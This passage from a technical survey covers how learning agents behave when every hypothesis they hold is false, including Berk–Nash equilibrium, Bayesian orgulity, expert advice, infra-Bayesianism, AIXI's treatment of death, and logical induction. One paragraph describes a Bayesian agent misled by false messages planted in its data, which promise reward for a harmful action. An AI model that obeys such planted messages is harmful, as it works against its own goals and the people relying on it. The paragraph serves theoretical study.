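Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium to describe the behaviour such an agent can settle into. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness is again relative entropy, but weighted by how often the player takes each action, so data from rare actions have little influence. They prove that an equilibrium exists in every finite game that meets their conditions, and that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

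In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. It believes that average demand is 40 − 3⅓ × price, so it expects the same revenue from both prices. At price 10 it expects to sell 6.7 units but sells only 2 on average. The loss is small, since average revenue is 66.7 instead of the 68 it would earn by always charging 2.

Other wrong models do more harm. In another of their examples, taken from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, an instructor praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so the next one is usually better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. The instructor's model doesn't allow for this, so criticism seems to help and praise seems to harm. If the instructor faces almost no penalty for misjudging a student, the instructor ends up criticizing nearly everybody.

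Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that is certain of one false thing, that its own ability is higher than it is. Its output is

$$\text{ability} + \varphi - L(\text{action} - \varphi) + \text{noise},$$

where $\varphi$ is an unknown feature of the situation and $L$ is the loss from an action that doesn't match it. For instance, a manager may not know how able a teammate is, and so how much work to delegate.

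Suppose that ability and $\varphi$ are both 0, that the agent believes its ability is 1, and that each unit of mismatch between its action and $\varphi$ lowers output by 0.8. The agent starts with the best action, 0, and gets an average output of 0 where it expected 1. It blames the situation and concludes that $\varphi$ is about −0.56. If it could not change its action, its estimate would stay there. But it switches its action to −0.56, which lowers output to about −0.44, so it lowers its estimate again. The process ends only when the agent believes that $\varphi$ is −5 and chooses −5 as its action, because output is then −4, as it expects.

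The agent thus loses output equal to four times its overestimate of its ability. An agent that underestimates its ability by 1 loses only 0.44, because a wrong action lowers its output and corrects its optimism about $\varphi$. If each unit of mismatch lowered output by 0.9, the overconfident agent would end up at −10 and lose 9, so the more the right action matters, the further the agent moves from it. Overconfidence does no lasting harm in the special case where output depends on ability and $\varphi$ only through a combination of the two, such as a team's total ability, because the agent's two errors cancel out.

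*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* proves that, under some regularity conditions, the agent's beliefs converge in this way with probability 1. In a laboratory study, *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, letting biased participants experiment and gather new information sometimes made their beliefs worse, which supports the theory.

### Whether the agent could notice

An agent cannot tell from its posterior weights that every hypothesis is false, but it can also compare its data with what its prior led it to expect. This is easy for the fair coin, because if either hypothesis were true, the log-odds in its favour after 10,000 tosses would be about 811, not 40.

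Grünwald and van Ommen describe a more general test. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian should assign a probability of at most $e^{-K}$ to its mixture beating a hypothesis drawn from its prior by $K$ units of log loss. In their regression experiment, the mixture was more than 30 units ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 data points. Under the agent's own prior, such an event had a probability of less than one in ten trillion.

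The overconfident agent passes such tests. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in the long run it predicts its average output correctly, and that the noise it infers has the same distribution as the real noise. Only a different action would expose the error. In the example above, action 0 would produce an output of 0, but the agent expects −8 and so has no reason to try it.

### Certain of success where failure is typical

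Bayesians often answer worries about the prior with convergence theorems, which show that an agent gives probability 1 to its own eventual success. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, turns these theorems into an objection. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

Suppose any binary stream is possible and an agent is trying to judge whether the stream is periodic, meaning that it repeats one finite block forever. The agent succeeds if its probability for "periodic" eventually stays at 1/2 or above when the stream is periodic, and below 1/2 when it isn't. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some continuations would bring this probability to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2. One such prior gives half its weight to a fair coin and divides the rest among all the periodic streams.

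An adversary can keep any open-minded agent changing its mind forever about, for example, whether a stream contains infinitely many 1s. The streams that cause this are typical in a sense that topologists use. Suppose two players take turns adding any finite number of digits to a stream. A set of streams is typical if the second player can always force the finished stream into it. The second player can swing the agent's opinion up and down on every turn, so failure is typical. Yet the agent, like every Bayesian, must assign failure probability zero. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

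The construction uses only the agent's yes-or-no answers, so a non-Bayesian learner that always stays open to both answers also fails on typical streams. Belot objects that a Bayesian agent cannot admit that it fails on typical streams. An agent that always answers "not periodic" does very well by the same standard, because it fails on only countably many streams.

Philosophers have offered several replies. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Simon Huttegger argued that the worry largely disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations, because the agent then expects only to be probably close to the truth and so allows for some chance of failure.

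In 2016, Adam Elga traced the certainty to countable additivity, an axiom of probability theory. Under this axiom, the probability that one of a countable list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian agent that gives up the axiom can assign a positive probability to failing. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the priors Elga proposed, and similar ones from Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, are deceptive rather than modest.

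Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argued against the topological standard itself in 2018. In the game with two players, the second player can also add a very long run of 0s at one turn and a much longer run of 1s at the next, so in a typical stream the frequency of 1s keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Agents who based their beliefs on this standard would have to expect frequencies never to settle, which is as extreme as the opinion Belot criticizes.

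How often the conflict arises depends on the problem. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems where Bayesian success is topologically typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems where it is not typical.

### Which failures another learner would have avoided

The question about periodic streams is unsolvable in the limit if every binary stream is possible, so no agent can always succeed, whatever its prior or method. In the other cases, some learner succeeds in every world the problem allows.

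| Failure | Possible worlds | A learner that succeeds in all of them | Does the failure affect a universal prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging between "0.4 heads" and "0.6 heads" | coins with any bias | one that follows the observed frequency | No |
| Preferring lucky classifiers | any source of independent labelled examples | one that uses the error-rate rule above | Not if a program can generate the data |
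| Switching between two prices | any average sales at each price | one that keeps trying both prices now and then | Not in this form, but the agent may stop testing a price |
| Blaming the situation for low output | any ability and any $\varphi$ | one that doubts its ability and varies its action | Only if the agent explores too little |
| Changing its mind for ever about whether the stream is periodic | all binary streams | none | Yes, but only on uncomputable streams |

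The universal mixture avoids the passive failures because it includes so many hypotheses. One of them is the fair coin, which would typically overtake "0.4 heads" and "0.6 heads" within about 1,000 tosses, even with a prior weight of one in a million. The periodic question cannot cause a failure on a computable stream either, because the mixture's weight moves to the actual stream.

Adding more hypotheses is not enough for an agent that acts. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior assigns the truth some probability, but it behaves much like Heidhues and colleagues' overconfident agent, which assigns the truth no probability.

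If the truth is uncomputable, Berk's theorem may not apply to the universal mixture, since there may be no closest hypothesis. For example, if no program can compute a coin's bias, the mixture contains coins with computable biases as close to it as we like, but none is the closest. Esponda and Pouzo's results also don't cover two AIXI agents playing matching pennies, because their proofs assume that players believe their environment is stationary.

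In the regression experiment, the mixture got far ahead of all its hypotheses in log loss, which is one of the warning signs that the truth lies outside them. This sign also can't appear with the universal mixture, because that mixture is itself one of the hypotheses it averages over.

One of Grünwald and Langford's results carries over to every stream. Suppose some computable rule guesses the next symbol wrongly with a long-run frequency $\mu$ below 1/2. A predictor that gives the rule's guess probability $1-\mu$ loses $H(\mu)$ bits per symbol in the long run, and the universal mixture loses at most a constant more in total. The mixture loses at least one bit on each wrong guess, so its long-run frequency of wrong guesses is at most $H(\mu)$. If the rule errs 1% of the time, the mixture errs at most about 8% of the time. If the rule errs 11% of the time, the bound is about 50%, which is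 no better than guessing at random. At $\mu = 1/2$ the bound is 100%, and the stream from Putnam's construction against the mixture reaches it.

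## Agents built on weaker assumptions

A predictor has little to gain by giving up Bayes' rule when its hypotheses include the true law. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* proves that, for any class of processes and any predictor, there is a prior with which a Bayesian predictor does almost as well on every process in the class. Its extra loss grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. The theorem doesn't cover processes outside the class, and researchers have designed other kinds of learner for those.

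### Prediction from expert advice

A learner that predicts from expert advice assumes nothing about the data stream. It has a list of $N$ experts, which may be hypotheses, programs or people, and tries to predict nearly as well as the best of them. A Bayesian mixture already achieves this with log loss, but its guarantee is much weaker with other losses, such as the number of wrong guesses.

Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk developed a more general method around 1990. An expert whose losses so far add up to $L_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner reacts to losses. At each step the learner picks an expert at random according to these weights and follows it. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected regret against the best expert after $n$ steps is at most

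$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

A low learning rate $\eta$ makes the learner slow to drop bad experts, and a high one makes it overreact to luck. The best rate gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{(n \ln N)/2}$ for $N$ experts and $n$ steps. For 1,000 experts and a million steps, the bound is about 1,860, or 0.002 per step. With log loss and $\eta = 1$, the weights are the same as those given by Bayes' rule.

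The learner has to choose at random because an adversary can make every guess of a deterministic learner wrong, even though one of the two experts "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. If the learner randomizes, the adversary has to choose the symbol before the learner flips its coin.

The method also works for an agent that sees only the reward of the action it took. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reports that with $K$ actions the lowest achievable regret over $n$ steps grows like $\sqrt{Kn}$, even if an adversary sets the rewards. But she calls the agent's goal modest, because regret here only compares the agent's reward at each step with what another action would have earned at that step after the same history.

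Suppose the agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so an agent with low regret learns to defect. It then earns 1 per round, although steady cooperation would have earned 2. Its regret is still low because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, and cooperating with an opponent that defects earns 0.

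### Slower Bayesian updating

Lowering the learning rate can also help a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false. The learner makes the posterior weight of each hypothesis $\nu$ proportional to $w_\nu\,\nu(x)^\eta$, where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight, $\nu(x)$ is the probability of the data under $\nu$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is below 1. With $\eta = 1/2$, the learner needs twice as much data to reach the same odds as with $\eta = 1$.

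Take again the coin that lands heads 55% of the time, and the hypotheses "0.4 heads" and "0.6 heads". Each head multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis, 0.4, against the better one by 2/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/2. The average factor is

$$0.55 \times \tfrac23 + 0.45 \times \tfrac32 \approx 1.04.$$

If 0.6 were the true probability, the average factor would be exactly 1. Here it is larger because a few lucky sequences raise the average, even though the odds nearly always shrink in the long run. These lucky sequences can mislead a learner with infinitely many bad hypotheses. If $\eta$ is below about 0.49, the average factor falls below 1, and the lucky sequences no longer outweigh the usual shrinkage.

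In Grünwald and Langford's example, setting $\eta = 1/2$ halves the penalty for the good classifier's mistakes to 0.361 bits per example, while the lucky classifier's penalty from the prior stays at 0.720 bits. Partly lucky classifiers do better than perfectly lucky ones under this rule, but none has a total penalty below 0.45 bits, so the rule favors the good classifier.

The learner usually cannot calculate the right rate, because it depends on the unknown truth. Peter Grünwald's Safe Bayes method, published in 2012, chooses the rate from the data. For each candidate rate, the learner goes through the data in order and records the expected log loss, on the next observation, of a hypothesis drawn at random from its current posterior. It then uses the rate with the lowest total. A single hypothesis is scored each time so that averaging cannot improve the result. In Grünwald and van Ommen's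 regression experiment, averaging gave an excellent log loss but bad predictions, so the log loss of the whole mixture would be a poor guide.

Safe Bayes doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true, but at least one still has to be useful, and the theory mainly covers independent observations. The learner also has to repeat its calculations for every candidate learning rate. If a coin is fair and the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, no positive learning rate makes the learner settle on one of them. A lower rate only makes its odds swing less.

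### Judging actions by the worst case

A learner can also represent its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, as in the theory of imprecise probability. A common rule is then to choose the action whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest.

Suppose button A always gives a reward of 0.4. Button B gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the agent knows only that the chance of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.9.

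| Button | Average under a uniform prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward under the uniform prior presses B, and an agent that chooses by the worst case presses A. Pressing A yields 0.1 more per press on average than pressing B if the true chance is 0.3, and 0.5 less if it is 0.9.

The set also distinguishes ignorance from a belief that the chances are equal. An agent that knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 refuses to bet one unit at even odds on heads or tails, because either bet could have an expected loss of 0.2 units. A Bayesian who considers the coin fair is indifferent between taking and refusing either bet.

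### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism extends this rule to agents that learn. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They argue that an agent inside the world cannot expect any of its hypotheses to describe the world completely, but may expect the world to have some simple properties that it can exploit. Each hypothesis therefore describes only part of how the world behaves and assumes that an imaginary adversary chooses the rest.

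For example, let symbol $n$ of a stream be 0 if some square above 1 divides $n$, and 1 otherwise, so that every fourth symbol is 0, and so is every ninth. *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023) considers a learner whose hypotheses are all finite-state machines. Such a learner can have low regret on every machine and still guess every symbol of this stream wrong, because none of the machines is likely to produce the stream for long.

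An infra-Bayesian learner can instead consider the hypothesis "every fourth symbol is 0, and an adversary chooses the others". If the adversary knows the learner's deterministic policy, it can make all the other guesses wrong, so the best the learner can guarantee is being right a quarter of the time. A learner with low regret against this hypothesis must therefore be right at least about a quarter of the time in the long run on every stream that fits it.

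However, it doesn't have to get the fourth symbols right. A learner that always guesses 1 is right on about 61% of this stream and meets the guarantee. Kosoy doesn't consider this a defect, since the learner's total success is what matters.

A passive predictor with unlimited computing power doesn't need infra-Bayesianism to learn a pattern that covers only part of its data. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that the universal mixture learns any computable pattern in part of a stream, even if the other symbols follow no law, provided its probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that act and have far fewer hypotheses.

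### Updating a set of distributions

If an agent updates each distribution in its set separately with Bayes' rule, it may abandon a plan that it had good reason to make. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

- In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side it saw and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

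Among plans without random choices, always saying "tails" has the best worst case, 0.5. Now the coin lands heads. Considered on its own, each answer pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. But the plan also had an expected value from the case where the coin landed tails, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts restores the original comparison:

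| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

For each member of its set, an infra-Bayesian agent stores a probability distribution, scaled by how well it predicted the data, and the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. If the set has only one member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

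### What infra-Bayesian agents can guarantee

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, treat a hypothesis $M$ as a rule that gives a convex set of distributions $M(a)$ for each action $a$. The environment may choose from this set differently at every step, depending on what the agent did before. They define regret against the reward that the hypothesis guarantees:

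$$\max_{\theta}\Big(T \max_{a}\min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments that obey $M$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If "A pays at least 0.5 on average" and "A pays at least 0.7 on average" are both true, an agent with low regret against both must average nearly 0.7.

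Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates which hypotheses hold by simulating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the odds imply too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means no bettor can keep profiting forever. The odds must therefore eventually become consistent with every true hypothesis on a finite list.

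Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, for two families of problems. In one family, linear equations constrain the possible distributions. In the other, the agent goes through $T$ episodes of $H$ steps in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and an adversary influences what happens next. The bound for this second family is about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, it takes around 50 million episodes to bring the bound below 0.1 per episode, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

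Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main experiment, one of two slot machines paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the player occasionally lost 1,000 on the better-paying machine. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one.

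| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In the mostly risky setting, choosing for the worst case protected the agent from a bad prior but did no better than relying on a good prior. In the mostly safe setting, a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

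The adversary may know the agent's policy, so the theory can also cover worlds that react to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, smaller prize behind. With prizes of 10 and 1, the agent built by Aryal and colleagues followed the best policy, leaving the smaller prize whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But the agent was given the rules in advance, so this result doesn't show that it could learn them.

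### Objections to worst-case choice

An agent that assumes the worst about everything can learn very little. Aryal and colleagues describe two machines whose chances of paying may change at every step, the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. Their agent always plays the second, even if the first keeps paying more, because an adversary might be luring it to the first. An agent with a uniform prior would also favour the second machine at the start, so the two agents differ here only in how they respond to evidence.

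Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and can learn which hypotheses hold. For example, it could learn to rely on the hypothesis "the first machine pays at least 0.6 on average" if that were included. The difficulty is then in choosing the hypotheses. If the designer leaves out a useful regularity, the agent has no guarantee of exploiting it, and if a hypothesis allows a disaster that nothing can prevent, the agent chooses its actions only for their effects in that disaster.

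*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes the general guarantees then available as "pretty weak" but suggests the theory may come closer to solving the problem. It also shows why a classical guarantee isn't enough. In its example, a Bayesian agent keeps finding messages in its data that falsely promise a large reward if it continues taking an action that lowers its reward. With a suitable prior, the agent obeys for most of its life, even though it would learn to act well in every environment among its hypotheses. The 2025 regret bounds are stronger than the guarantees described as weak in 2023, but they still apply only to restricted classes of problems.

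### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Programs in the universal mixture can stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one. The missing probability is a minor technical problem for a predictor, but an agent has to assign it some value.

The probabilities a semimeasure assigns to the possible next observations can sum to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes AIXI's usual value, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

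The value of death therefore stays at 0 even if all the other rewards change. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 at every step, and one available action would certainly kill it. Living has a value of 0.6 and dying a value of 0, so the agent lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living has a value of −0.4, and the agent chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. With ordinary probabilities that sum to 1, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change any choice.

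They also prove that AIXI becomes certain of its own survival, whatever the true risk. If one environment carries a 10% risk of death at each step and another is safe but otherwise identical, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the safe one by 1/0.9. After 50 steps, the odds have grown by a factor of about 194. Only death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. The result covers only the actions the agent takes, so AIXI may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it.

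Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that a semimeasure's missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, so they propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next. The semimeasure then represents the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as it does. The agent uses the lowest expected value over this set, known as the Choquet integral.

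One of their examples shows how the two interpretations can differ. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise the environment stops producing observations. There are no other rewards, and the reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

| Policy | Value if missing probability is death | Value if it is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | 1 | 1 |
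| Always the risky action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that expects death assumes it will get no reward after the environment stops. An ignorant agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which here gives a reward of 1 at every step, so it prefers the risky action. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the ignorance value then equals the standard value. Under the ignorance interpretation, adding a constant to every reward never changes the agent's choice, because the rewards in the worst continuation shift by the same amount.

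Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a program can approximate the ignorance value from below if it can approximate both the environment and a continuous, non-negative utility function from below. The death value generally can't be approximated this way when rewards can be negative. The result does not make AIXI computable, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst. Someone might instead find a good justification for rescaling the probabilities.

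### Logical induction

Every design so far treats uncertainty as a lack of data, but a learner can also lack the time to work out what follows from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, such as statements about what a program will print, before anyone has proved or refuted them.

The method runs a simulated market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price on day $n$ is the probability the method assigns to the statement that day. A separate process proves more and more theorems. A trader is a polynomial-time program that decides each day what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A method is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

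Suppose a program can quickly generate a series of theorems that take very long to prove. If the theorems' prices stayed below 0.9, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 0.1 in profit and repeat forever. The prices must therefore approach 1, often long before the proofs arrive. Similarly, if no efficient trader can find a pattern in some distant digits of π, the inductor eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 1/10.

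To set the prices, the algorithm goes through a list of all traders, gives each a limited budget and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders can make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must change their orders continuously as prices change. A trader cannot, for instance, switch abruptly from buying to selling at a price of 1/2.

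This approach replaces the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses with a standard that its algorithm provably meets. But the guarantee applies only in the long run. The algorithm can assign any finite number of bad probabilities, and there is no useful limit on how long it takes to improve. It is also far too slow for practical use, and it assigns probabilities without choosing actions.

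### Putnam's conflict and traps

Putnam's construction defeats each of these designs that a program can run. On the stream it produces, a learner with computable experts is wrong at least half the time on average. Its regret bound still holds, so every expert on its list must also be wrong nearly half the time or more. An infra-Bayesian agent's guarantee also holds, but the stream fits no hypothesis on its list under which the agent could be sure of doing much better than random guessing. Slower updating doesn't help either, because the resulting predictor is still computable.

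A logical inductor's probabilities approach 1/2 on the stream built against it. A trader would have to run the inductor to predict the next symbol, and that takes longer than traders are allowed. The inductor eventually learns each symbol, once the theorem-proving process has calculated it, but Putnam demanded the right prediction in advance. AIXI can meet that demand under either interpretation of missing probability, but only because no program can run it.

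All of these designs also fail in environments with traps. In the earlier example, one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that uses expert advice has no further regret once it is behind the wrong door, because every action there earns 0. Safe Bayes and logical induction can supply beliefs about the doors, but an agent using either method still can't test a door without opening it.

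An infra-Bayesian agent that treats the two possibilities as separate hypotheses has large regret under one of them. If it puts both into a single hypothesis, opening either door has a worst case of 0. Its regret is zero even if it picks the wrong door, but only because the hypothesis guarantees no more than 0 for either door. Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem in their results on episodes by letting the agent start over in each one.

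Choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome protects an agent that has a safe option, such as a third door that always gives a reward of 1/2. The agent takes that door every time, so it is never trapped, but it also never learns which of the other doors gives a reward of 1.
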